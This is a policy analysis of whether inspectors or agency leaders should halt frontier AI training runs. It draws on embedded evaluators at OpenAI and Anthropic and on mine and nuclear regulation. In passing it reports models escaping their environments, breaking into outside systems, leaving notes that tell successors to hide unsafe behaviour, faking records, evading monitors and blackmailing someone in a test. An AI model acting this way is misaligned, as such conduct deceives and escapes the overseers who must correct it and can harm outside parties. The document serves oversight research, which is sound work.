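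Engineers can prepare for planned maintenance by saving a checkpoint and lining up other jobs for the chips. An inspector responding to an escape can't give them time to do this, so a company that expects sudden halts has to leave room for them in its schedule. It may therefore finish a model later than it could have, even if the inspector never halts anything.

News of a halt can do damage out of proportion to the halt's length. Customers and investors may assume that the danger was serious, and a later finding that the alarm was false may get less attention. Rivals can also use the news. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks, which had probably begun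 before it made that claim.

It is hard to judge from the 2026 pauses how much customers or investors would punish a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic reported no loss of revenue or funding from their pauses. They also announced the pauses alongside news that their models had broken into other people's systems, so even if the market had clearly reacted, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the reaction was to the pauses and how much was to the break-ins.

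## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic: can they judge when to stop?

The cost of halting a training run, which is small for half an hour but large for a day, depends largely on how quickly an inspector can tell a harmless alert from a dangerous one. The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators in 2026 show that an outsider can know far less about a run than an engineer does.

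### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He also argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

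An employee working on a training run can usually read its code, search its logs and ask the colleague who wrote the scoring why it rewards what it does. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes similar access for outside evaluators, who would observe models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture has promised "a dedicated team" without giving its size.

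Anthropic still makes the decisions. It describes the safety of its models as its own responsibility and will keep training and releasing them while the evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried embedded evaluation on a small scale before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. The two could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises.

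The researchers found several weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals.

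The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find faults the company's own engineers have missed, if they can see the code and talk to the people who wrote it. But this took two specialists three weeks. An inspector responding to an alert has only minutes, so they would need to have done that kind of work beforehand.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce test models for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

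| Evaluator | Staff and duration | What they may see | Whom they may talk to | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI pilot | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff | A broad summary, after redaction |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Six people, four months | Code, training data, RL results and checkpoints, for agreed models and periods | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after redaction |
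| METR, OpenAI | Not stated | Checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records from the largest RL run | Unclear | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce, OpenAI | Number not stated, six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings on released models only, after redaction |
| Goodfire, OpenAI | Not stated | Internal workings of models, including during training | Unclear | Findings as the work proceeds |
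| Accenture, Anthropic | "A dedicated team"; investment planned over five years | Access comparable to an employee's | Employees | No settled rules |

Transluce's terms give it no say over whether a run continues, and press accounts of the other agreements mention no such power.

Apollo's access is the best documented. Its team will look for signs that a model tries to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether someone reading the model's reasoning could detect it. The team can study the reasoning and scores recorded during RL runs and question intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual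 property, but not merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer outside that group who is worried about a run therefore can't quietly tell an evaluator. Apollo may publish what approved staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these rules at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

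METR's task is the closest to an inspector's. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and it will set its own priorities within the access it has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges the scope is narrower than METR proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.) METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, similar to that of an employee studying the same questions.

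Under the agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. A decision to halt training nearly always concerns an unreleased model, so the public would not learn from Transluce's report that one was dangerous. The complete report does go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Transluce can take disputes over its access to the same committee. Transluce can therefore raise concerns with people above the company's management, but the process is slow.

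Goodfire will monitor training runs and help debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

### A stop power without information

Critics of letting inspectors halt training runs can argue that this authority is only as useful as the information inspectors act on. For example, suppose an inspector receives 1,000 alerts, of which five are real. Each halt costs $500,000, roughly the cost of leaving 100,000 chips idle for two and a half hours, and each real incident does $50 million of damage unless somebody stops it.

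The power to halt has no value if the inspector can't tell the alerts apart. Halting every time costs $500 million and prevents only $250 million of damage, so never halting is better.

Now suppose the inspector can read the transcripts and recognises 90 per cent of the real alerts, while mistaking 5 per cent of the harmless ones for real. The inspector then orders about 54 halts, which cost $27 million and prevent $225 million of damage. If the company lets the inspector see so little that they can recognise only 30 per cent of the real alerts, the halts cost almost as much but prevent only $75 million of damage.

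The November terms leave OpenAI considerable control over that percentage. It approves the people Transluce sends, chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview and decides on requests for more access. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. The May warnings before the Hugging Face attack came from a single team, so an evaluator who could interview only approved employees could easily have missed them.

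But an agency head would depend on the same information, received later and in summary. If the company controls what the inspector sees, it also controls most of what the agency head hears. The argument therefore supports giving inspectors a legal right to read logs, draw their own samples and interview anyone in private, but it does little to show that the agency head should make the decision.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Anthropic agrees that nobody has settled what evaluators should see or how they should report. Some standards do exist for parts of the work. Transluce will document the conditions it works under using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve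 research organisations. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out principles for reporting results and refers to existing guidance on disclosure. These documents cover what evaluators should report more fully than what companies must give them access to.

Some evidence supports the claim that access will deepen. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessment mainly as testing models to check claims about their abilities and safeguards, whereas METR can now study the records of a training run. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. But two months after Altman promised access comparable to an employee's, Transluce says its present access is "not comparable". OpenAI can widen or narrow the arrangement within the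 terms of whatever it has signed.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise, and Korbak called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise". Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, so an inspector would need the law to protect employees who talk.

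### Whether the evaluators are independent

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on embedded evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks AI companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The evaluators should keep editorial control and publish the terms of their access. No AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.

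Accenture appears not to meet the condition about other business, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation, and in other industries this arrangement has tended to soften findings. Anthropic says that pooled or government money should replace its own in the long run.

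Groups that take no such money have also been criticised. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces overlapping careers among the letter's backers. For instance, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of another member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also argues that many of these groups grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

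Such ties make it harder to give any of these groups the legal power to halt a competitor's run, since the company affected could cite these ties in court, even though they don't show that any finding is wrong. A public official with no shares, no clients and a fixed salary would have fewer such ties, at least at first.

### What an anomaly looks like from outside

A model's average score in an RL run sometimes rises suddenly. The model may have learned to do the task or found a way to fool the grader. The graph looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read the attempts and know what the grader checks to tell which happened. In pretraining, a faulty chip or a bad batch of text can make the loss jump, and engineers who have seen dozens of such jumps will ignore one that alarms a newcomer.

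The more worrying signs may not affect the score. During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes for later versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Anyone who read such a note would understand it, but an inspector who had only the training curves would have no reason to look for one.

Apollo Research argues that third parties should routinely assess whole training runs, because tests of the finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The assessor would examine intermediate checkpoints, the training tasks, records of the model's attempts at them, and the scoring. It would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs, and so could establish whether the company had seen a problem and carried on. Findings would influence the company's decisions through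 review and publicity. For the OpenAI pilot, Apollo has secured what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under.

Insiders and outsiders both struggle to read enough of the evidence. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have difficulty inspecting the large volume of records that agents produce, and that the AI tools they use to help also need evaluation, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack discovered.

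An inspector who reads only a random sample of attempts can miss hundreds of escapes. Suppose the inspector reads 1,000 attempts out of 100,000. If 0.3 per cent of all attempts were escapes, or about 300, the chance of finding none in the sample would be (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This calculation assumes that the inspector drew the sample and would recognise every escape. If the company picked the 1,000 attempts, the inspector could learn almost nothing about the rest from them.

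Formal tests have their own uncertainties. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more as testing moves from a single model to a system and then to many agents. Apollo and OpenAI also found in earlier joint work that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

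An inspector could also misread a result that the testers had worked hard to produce. In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional person's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the researchers had set out to obtain blackmail and kept removing other options until they got it. They defend the method as a way to learn what a model can do under pressure, but the result isn't good evidence of what a model will do in an ordinary run. That July the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such studies for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

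The events of 2026 are stronger evidence than test results, because nobody had asked the models to break into Hugging Face or reach a public chatbot. So although uncertainty about tests is a good reason to hesitate before halting a run over a disturbing test result, it is a poor reason to delay once a model is already acting outside its environment.

### Finding and paying inspectors

Few people have the experience this work requires. Tom's Guide repeats a rough estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are working towards artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. If staffing one post around the clock takes five people, covering five companies would take 25, about an eighth of the safety workers in the film's estimate.

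Those 25 would be enough to keep one person at each company at a time. Apollo alone is sending six to OpenAI for a single set of questions. Governments already have some specialists, including those at the UK institute and the American centre that tests models before release, but these people have other work.

Pay makes recruitment harder. The ordinary US federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times as much, partly in shares. Special pay rules can raise this limit for a few posts. An inspectorate would also compete with private evaluators, now that Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $2 billion. It would probably have to recruit some people from the companies it oversees, and lose others to them. OpenAI and its rivals already worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor.

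The shortage of specialists is a reason to have them work centrally, where a few can advise on every company, and to give the person on site a simpler task.

### Recognising an unmet condition

An inspector may be able to judge when to stop a training run without understanding it better than the engineers do. A fire officer can close a theatre because the exits are locked without knowing how the lighting works. Similarly, an agency could require a company to state the conditions under which a run is safe, and the inspector would only have to notice when one of them no longer held.

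Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulation should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has thought of every serious way the model could do harm, that the test tasks resemble the real danger closely enough, and that testers have drawn out everything the model can do. The company, which knows most about the model, then has to show that these assumptions hold, and the regulator looks for flaws in its argument.

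The two concede that many of these assumptions "cannot currently be well justified". If an inspector had to halt every run that rested on an unjustified assumption, few frontier runs would continue. Somebody has to decide which failures should stop a run immediately, which should be fixed by a deadline and which can be tolerated. That decision suits agency leadership because it takes expertise and a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and there is time to make it before the run starts.

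Inspectors are suited to judging conditions that have a plain factual answer, such as whether the model can reach the internet, whether the monitor is receiving its records, and whether staff have explained an alert within the time allowed. Whether a model is secretly working against its developers has no such plain answer, and Apollo is giving six people four months to study the question.

Inspectors need evidence that is unfiltered by the company to judge even a simple condition. If agents can evade the only monitor, the condition will appear to hold whether or not it does. A separate record of network traffic that neither the model nor the company's staff can alter would be more useful than placing an inspector among the engineers. In the September escape, one logged request to an outside chatbot disproved OpenAI's assumption that the model was offline. An inspector could have seen this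 from the log without knowing why the model sent the request.

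## Mine inspectors: closure orders issued by one official

A US mine inspector can order everyone out of part of a mine without asking a superior or a judge. These inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor. Mining companies have challenged some of their orders, and the cases show how one official's decision to stop work can go wrong.

Under section 107(a) of the 1977 Mine Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must decide how far the dangerous area extends and order the company to withdraw everyone from it, except for a few people, chiefly those correcting the problem (U.S. Code, *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*). The Act defines an imminent danger as any condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it. This applies even if the company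 has broken no rule. The company can ask for a review within 30 days (PolicyRisk, *Title 30, §817*), but reviewers and courts may not suspend the order in the meantime (U.S. Code, 2024). Courts have accepted closing a mine before any review as constitutional when the danger is urgent.

Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which oversees most other workplaces, cannot issue closure orders. They must warn the workers and the employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor act. The agency can then ask a federal court for an order, according to OSHA's *Imminent Danger*. A judge can grant a temporary order without notifying the employer, but the law limits it to five days. A stop therefore needs an inspector, a senior official and a judge to agree, which would be hard to arrange in the 30 minutes OpenAI allows its staff to dismiss an alert. Workers can sue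 if the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, but they may not succeed. In 2020, groups acting for workers at a Maid-Rite plant sued over OSHA's failure to act on an alleged COVID-19 danger. The court dismissed the case and the groups appealed, according to *Workers Aim to Outmaneuver OSHA and Seek Court Relief*, by the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips.

### How often inspectors use the power

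*Imminent Danger* (Eiter, Hrica and Willmer, 2018) counted 1,821 imminent-danger orders at metal and non-metal mines, which include quarries and gravel pits, from 2010 to 2016. That is about 260 a year, and coal mines would add more. These orders are still a small part of an inspector's work. MSHA's *By the Numbers FY 1978-2025* lists about 173,000 citations and orders of every kind at these mines for fiscal years 2013 to 2015. *Imminent Danger* counted 811 imminent-danger orders for roughly the same period, or about one in 200.

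Most of the dangers were obvious. Of the 797 orders that Eiter and colleagues could classify, 65 per cent concerned a worker who had skipped a single safety procedure. In one case, a driver was walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, without fall protection. Stopping him may have delayed the company's work by a few minutes.

The published figures don't show how often inspectors are wrong. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set*, which goes back to 2000, and the annual totals both leave out orders that were later vacated (cancelled), and neither shows how many orders companies contested. Court rulings don't give a reliable error rate either, because companies are more likely to fight the orders they expect to overturn. An AI regulator that wanted to know its rate of false stops would have to publish its cancelled halts from the start.

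A company that contests an order goes first to an administrative law judge. Either side can then appeal to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a tribunal separate from MSHA. Under the Commission's test, MSHA must show that the inspector reasonably concluded there was an imminent danger, given what the inspector knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A sincere but unreasonable belief isn't enough. An order can stand even if the danger turns out to have been small, provided the inspector made reasonable enquiries.

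### Two orders against one company

On 13 August 2012 an inspector named Larry McDonald ordered mining to stop in one area of an Alabama coal mine run by Jim Walter Resources. The reading on his methane detector had begun to fluctuate as he walked through the mine. He raised the detector into a hollow in the roof, about seven feet by five and two feet deep, and it showed more than 5 per cent methane. Methane can explode when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air. The company's safety supervisor and the miners' representative, who were walking with him, got the same result on their own detectors. McDonald also believed he had earlier seen, in the same passage, a supply vehicle of a type that can throw sparks.

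Parts of the inspector's case later looked weaker. Company witnesses disputed that the vehicle had been in the passage. When he gave the order, the vehicle was at least 200 feet away, and the company had taken it out of service to repair a minor oil leak. Miners cleared the gas in under 20 minutes by extending a ventilation curtain.

In *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, the Commission upheld the order in 2015 by three votes to two, after about three years of legal argument over a 20-minute repair. Commissioner Nakamura thought it reasonable to expect that the vehicle might return and ignite the gas before anyone had cleared it. The detector had gone off its scale, so McDonald could not tell how much methane lay higher up. Two colleagues agreed but went further, and would let an inspector order withdrawal whenever methane reached an explosive level where miners work or travel,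 without looking for an ignition source. The two dissenters counted seven things that had to happen before the vehicle could cause an explosion, starting with its return to service. They added that McDonald had slightly delayed the repair by insisting that the company first cut the power and move miners out.

An order issued on 25 June 2007 at another of the company's mines was not upheld. At 11:23 a.m. the inspector Danny Crumpton measured 10 per cent methane, with enough oxygen for an explosion, behind a seal that closed off part of the mine. Two more readings, about an hour apart, were also in the explosive range. MSHA had not yet approved the company's plan for dealing with the gas, so a new emergency rule required the company to withdraw people from the affected area. Crumpton had decided on imminent-danger orders before, but he did not issue one at that point. After a high reading at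 a second seal at 1:50 p.m., he went to a telephone and called the assistant district manager, Gary Wirth, who told him at 2:20 to issue the order.

Wirth applied an unwritten rule, shared by some MSHA officials, that any reading within a set range was an imminent danger. The only source of ignition he had considered was a roof fall, and Crumpton had seen no sign that one was coming. In *Jim Walter Resources, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor*, Judge Zielinski (2007) vacated the order. He thought it "extremely doubtful" that Wirth was better placed than Crumpton to judge the danger. Wirth was really enforcing the emergency rule, and Crumpton could have done that with an ordinary citation, followed by a withdrawal order if the company did not comply.

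The official further from the scene made the mistake, which counts against sending every decision upwards. The mistake is weaker evidence against agency leadership in general, because Wirth was a local manager who had adopted his colleagues' habit. His involvement also delayed the order by no more than half an hour. An order can also fail in court even when the danger is real. In this case the gas was explosive, and 12 miners had died at the Sago mine the year before in an explosion that began in a sealed area.

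### When a fixed rule replaces judgement

In early 2004 the Mine Safety and Health Administration had inspectors checking the ventilation at the Cumberland coal mine in Pennsylvania 24 hours a day, much as an AI inspectorate might watch a training run. They issued four imminent-danger orders in three weeks. A judge vacated two, and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission vacated the other two in *Secretary of Labor v. Cumberland Coal Resources, LP* (2006).

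Ronald Tolliver, the inspector in those last two cases, had measured 4.8 and 5.0 per cent methane. Colleagues had told him to issue an order whenever methane exceeded 4.5 per cent. The majority held that this instruction left him no judgement to exercise, and that he had not found out enough about conditions elsewhere in the mine. It also cited MSHA's policy against using such orders for "control purposes", which here meant keeping methane within limits. The only dissenter pointed to Tolliver's testimony that he had feared an explosion.

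The ruling matters for the idea that an AI inspector should halt a run whenever a stated condition fails. The Commission confined it to the facts of the case, but Zielinski relied on it a year later when he vacated Wirth's order. Fixed triggers are lawful elsewhere in mining. Companies must withdraw miners from places where they are cutting coal when methane reaches 1.5 per cent, well below the explosive level. Cumberland's MSHA-approved plan required the company to cut power to the coal face at 4.5 per cent, and Tolliver acted before Cumberland could do so.

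An AI law could similarly make an unexplained internet connection sufficient grounds for halting a training run. If the law gave inspectors only a general power to act on imminent danger, a company could challenge a halt by arguing that the inspector had merely followed a checklist.

### Misuse and holding back

In both the Cumberland and Crumpton cases, the reviewers criticised officials' reasoning and instructions, not their honesty. Inspectors have a separate power to issue an order when a company fails to correct a fault by their deadline, and a complaint about this power came closer to alleging harassment. In 2016 the Commission vacated several such orders at a Minnesota mine because the inspector had set arbitrary deadlines. According to the National Law Review's *Citing Abuse of Discretion, Mining Commission Vacates Minnesota Inspector's Orders*, some inspectors had recently begun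 setting short deadlines and extending them if they saw progress. An AI inspector could put similar pressure on a company by repeatedly renewing a short halt.

Poor records make misuse harder to detect. Mine inspectors can give an imminent-danger order orally and write it down later. The law firm Fennemore's *MSHA OIG Audit* (2021) reports that more than 1,000 records lacked details such as when an inspector gave the oral order and to whom. It summarizes the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021). To show that an inspector acted unreasonably, a company needs to know what the inspector said and when.

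There is less evidence of inspectors holding back, partly because a judge has nothing to review when an inspector decides not to issue an order. Crumpton had explosive readings and waited nearly three hours. Zielinski treated this as an experienced inspector's judgement, but the record would have been much the same if the inspector had been timid. In a later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General estimated that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 inspections while reporting that it had done nearly all mandatory inspections. These missed visits don't show that inspectors saw dangers and ignored them.

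Political leaders may also influence how firmly inspectors act, even when inspectors hold the formal power. Ogletree Deakins' *A Look Back and a Look at What's Ahead* claims that MSHA's use of its more aggressive tactics swings back and forth between administrations. The firm represents employers, and the tactics it describes are repeat visits and investigations of individual managers, not imminent-danger orders. But an agency head could still discourage halts through the priorities they set for inspectors, without overruling any orders.

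### How far the comparison holds

Mine inspectors mostly act on what they have seen. In 1995 a judge threw out an order that MSHA had based on reports of how miners were moving roof supports, partly because no inspector had personally observed an imminent danger, according to Ezel's *FMSHRC ALJ decision Docket SE 95-404-R*. An AI inspector would nearly always have to work from logs. McDonald also had to rely on indirect evidence, since methane is invisible. His reading was good evidence because two other people repeated it on separate instruments and everyone knew what 5 per cent meant.

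A log of a model's request to an outside server comes close to that standard if nobody at the company can alter it, but a score on a test for deception does not. OpenAI's agents also faked some of their own records, a problem mine inspectors don't face when they measure gas. The mining example therefore supports letting an inspector halt a run over something the model has done outside its environment, but not over what a test suggests it might do.

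The legal test would narrow the power further, because it compares how soon the harm could come with how long the problem would take to correct. Agents already attacking another company's servers would probably meet the test, but a pretraining run whose finished model might be dangerous in three months would not, since there is time to act first.

Pausing is at least as suitable for a training run as withdrawing miners is for a mine. Withdrawal protects the miners but leaves the gas in place, whereas a pause stops everything the model is doing in that run. The OSHA law has an exception for staff who keep a continuous process able to resume without a complete shutdown, according to PolicyRisk's *§662 Injunction Proceedings*. Engineers saving a checkpoint would need a similar exception.

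An AI inspector would also need milder orders than a halt. The dissenters in McDonald's case quoted a federal appeals court that had called section 107(a) "an emergency blunderbuss, unsubtle and extreme". The court contrasted it with post-accident orders, which inspectors can tailor to the situation. An order to cut a model's network access would be similarly tailored.

An AI company would lack one check that mine inspectors have. The miners' representative who walked with McDonald had his own detector and a direct interest in the result. The people an escaped model might harm work elsewhere and would have no representative on site.

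One reason not to give AI inspectors the mine inspector's power is that there are far fewer AI developers than mines. MSHA oversaw 12,568 mines in the 2025 fiscal year, with an average of 26 miners each, and its leaders could hardly decide hundreds of urgent orders a year across so many small sites. With about five leading AI developers, an agency's leaders could follow every major training run. Mines also get an average of only 41 hours of on-site inspection a year, so an inspector who leaves without acting may not return for months. An inspector based at an AI company could keep watching while a superior decided, though this would help little if a model were already acting outside the company.

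Mistaken halts would also cost more at AI developers. McDonald's order stopped work in one area of a mine, while halting the 100,000-chip run in the earlier example costs $200,000 an hour. And with few halts to review, judges would take years to set limits on AI inspectors' power like those that past rulings set for mine inspectors.

Unsettled standards are another reason for caution. Five commissioners considered a confirmed reading of methane at an explosive level in a passage that miners used, and split three ways over whether it was an imminent danger and why. AI regulators have no equivalent of the 5 per cent line, so an inspector with the same general power would probably make more mistakes, and reviewers would have less basis for judging the inspector's decisions. But waiting for standards to settle can also do harm. Congress passed or strengthened mine safety laws in 1941, 1952 and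 1969, each time after methane explosions had killed dozens or hundreds of miners.

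## The Davis-Besse reactor: a shutdown decision kept by agency leadership

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, but unlike mine inspectors, they cannot order work to stop. That power belongs to the five commissioners, whom the president appoints. They have authorized the director of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation to sign shutdown orders.

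In November 2001 the director forwarded a draft order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by 31 December, so that its owner could inspect it for cracks. Less than two weeks later he dropped the order and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole into the steel cap over the reactor.

Two investigations reconstructed the decision. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General asked why the agency never issued the shutdown order in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked the same question in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), and also asked why nobody had noticed the corrosion.

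### The evidence for a shutdown

The reactor vessel's cap, called the vessel head, is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles pass through it, and most of them hold the rods that control the nuclear reaction. The cooling water inside contains boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel if it leaks out and stays liquid. A crack along a nozzle usually leaks long before it becomes dangerous, but a crack around a nozzle is more serious because the pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the head and let the cooling water escape. If the emergency systems then failed, the core could melt.

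In early 2001 operators found cracks of this second kind at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the operators of all reactors of the same general type how they would check for the cracks. It asked operators of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown and scarce equipment. Staff chose the date because they thought five months would give operators time to arrange both, and it had no scientific basis.

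By November, the owners of ten of the 12 reactors had inspected them or agreed to. The NRC gave an eleventh, D.C. Cook Unit 2, an extra 19 days because it had already been shut for part of the year. Only FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, still wanted to wait for the reactor's next refuelling, on 30 March 2002. Yet operators had found cracked nozzles at all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer, and three of those had the more dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy's photographs of Davis-Besse's vessel head were too poor to show that it was sound.

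FirstEnergy argued that earlier inspections and its own analyses showed the reactor was safe. It said that a separate shutdown, a few months before the one needed for refuelling, would be expensive and might strain winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio. The company also said that it would struggle to book the specialists, and that they would receive more radiation than during a refuelling inspection. These arguments did not persuade the NRC's staff. The agency's lawyers raised no objection to the draft order, which described the situation as potentially hazardous.

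### How officials dropped the order

The order reached the commissioners on 21 November, and officials could have issued it from 29 November onward. On about 27 November the director had a senior manager call FirstEnergy's president and ask what the company could offer to avoid it. FirstEnergy replied that afternoon with a list. It would shut down six weeks earlier than planned, lower the temperature of the hottest cooling water from 605°F to 598°F, and do less maintenance on its backup systems so they would be available in an emergency. It also promised to assign an operator solely to start emergency cooling.

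One official later told GAO that these measures were "window dressing", since a seven-degree reduction over seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff did value the dedicated operator, but they learned only after accepting the offer that this person would have other duties too.

Between 12 and 16 staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer. Three wanted to go ahead with the order. A manager then asked a narrower question, whether a nozzle was likely to come out before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. One of the three, the risk analyst Steven Long, described the meeting in a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). He wrote that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers, and that in the first vote the managers had opposed the order and the reviewers had supported it. He also denied that his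 answer to the narrower question meant he saw no significant safety concern.

The next day the director asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent, and he accepted FirstEnergy's offer. The NRC could find no record of what staff had said at the meeting or who had attended. The agency took a year to send FirstEnergy the written assessment it had promised. GAO concluded that the surviving documents did not contain enough information to show whether the decision was reasonable.

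### The risk estimate

The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a reactor, so it borrowed its guidance on changes to operating licences, which sets out five principles: the plant should meet current rules, keep several layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the result. Staff told the commissioners' assistants on 30 November that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five. The exception was the principle about risk, so the decision depended heavily on the risk estimates.

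Staff estimated a 1-in-50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such a leak would damage the core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying them gives

added risk of core damage = 0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

or about 1 in 18,500. The guidance generally rules out a change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 per year, so the estimate was more than five times too high. For the seven extra weeks alone the NRC put the risk at 1 in 200,000, ten times the level its guidance suggests for relaxing a plant's operating limits. Officials answered that seven weeks was a short time and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. They later disputed that this was the figure they had used.

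GAO's consultants, three nuclear engineering professors, thought the true risk was even higher because the calculation left out corrosion, and that the figure was too uncertain to have much value. FirstEnergy's assessment had excluded the four nozzles nearest the centre. According to Long, these included the only nozzle that turned out to have a crack around it and the two with corrosion beside them.

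Long objected to the standard as well as the data. The NRC had never said how much risk was too much, but he inferred from its past decisions that the limit had to be above 1 in 10,000 per year. At that level, two of the country's 69 reactors of this type could lose a nozzle every year and the average risk would still be below the limit (2/69 × 0.0027 is about 0.00008). But the NRC's rules require an "extremely low probability" of such a failure. He also pointed out that the calculation started on 1 January, although Davis-Besse had already run for 150 days since the August request. Including those days would have made the period of risk about four times as long.

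### What a shutdown would have cost

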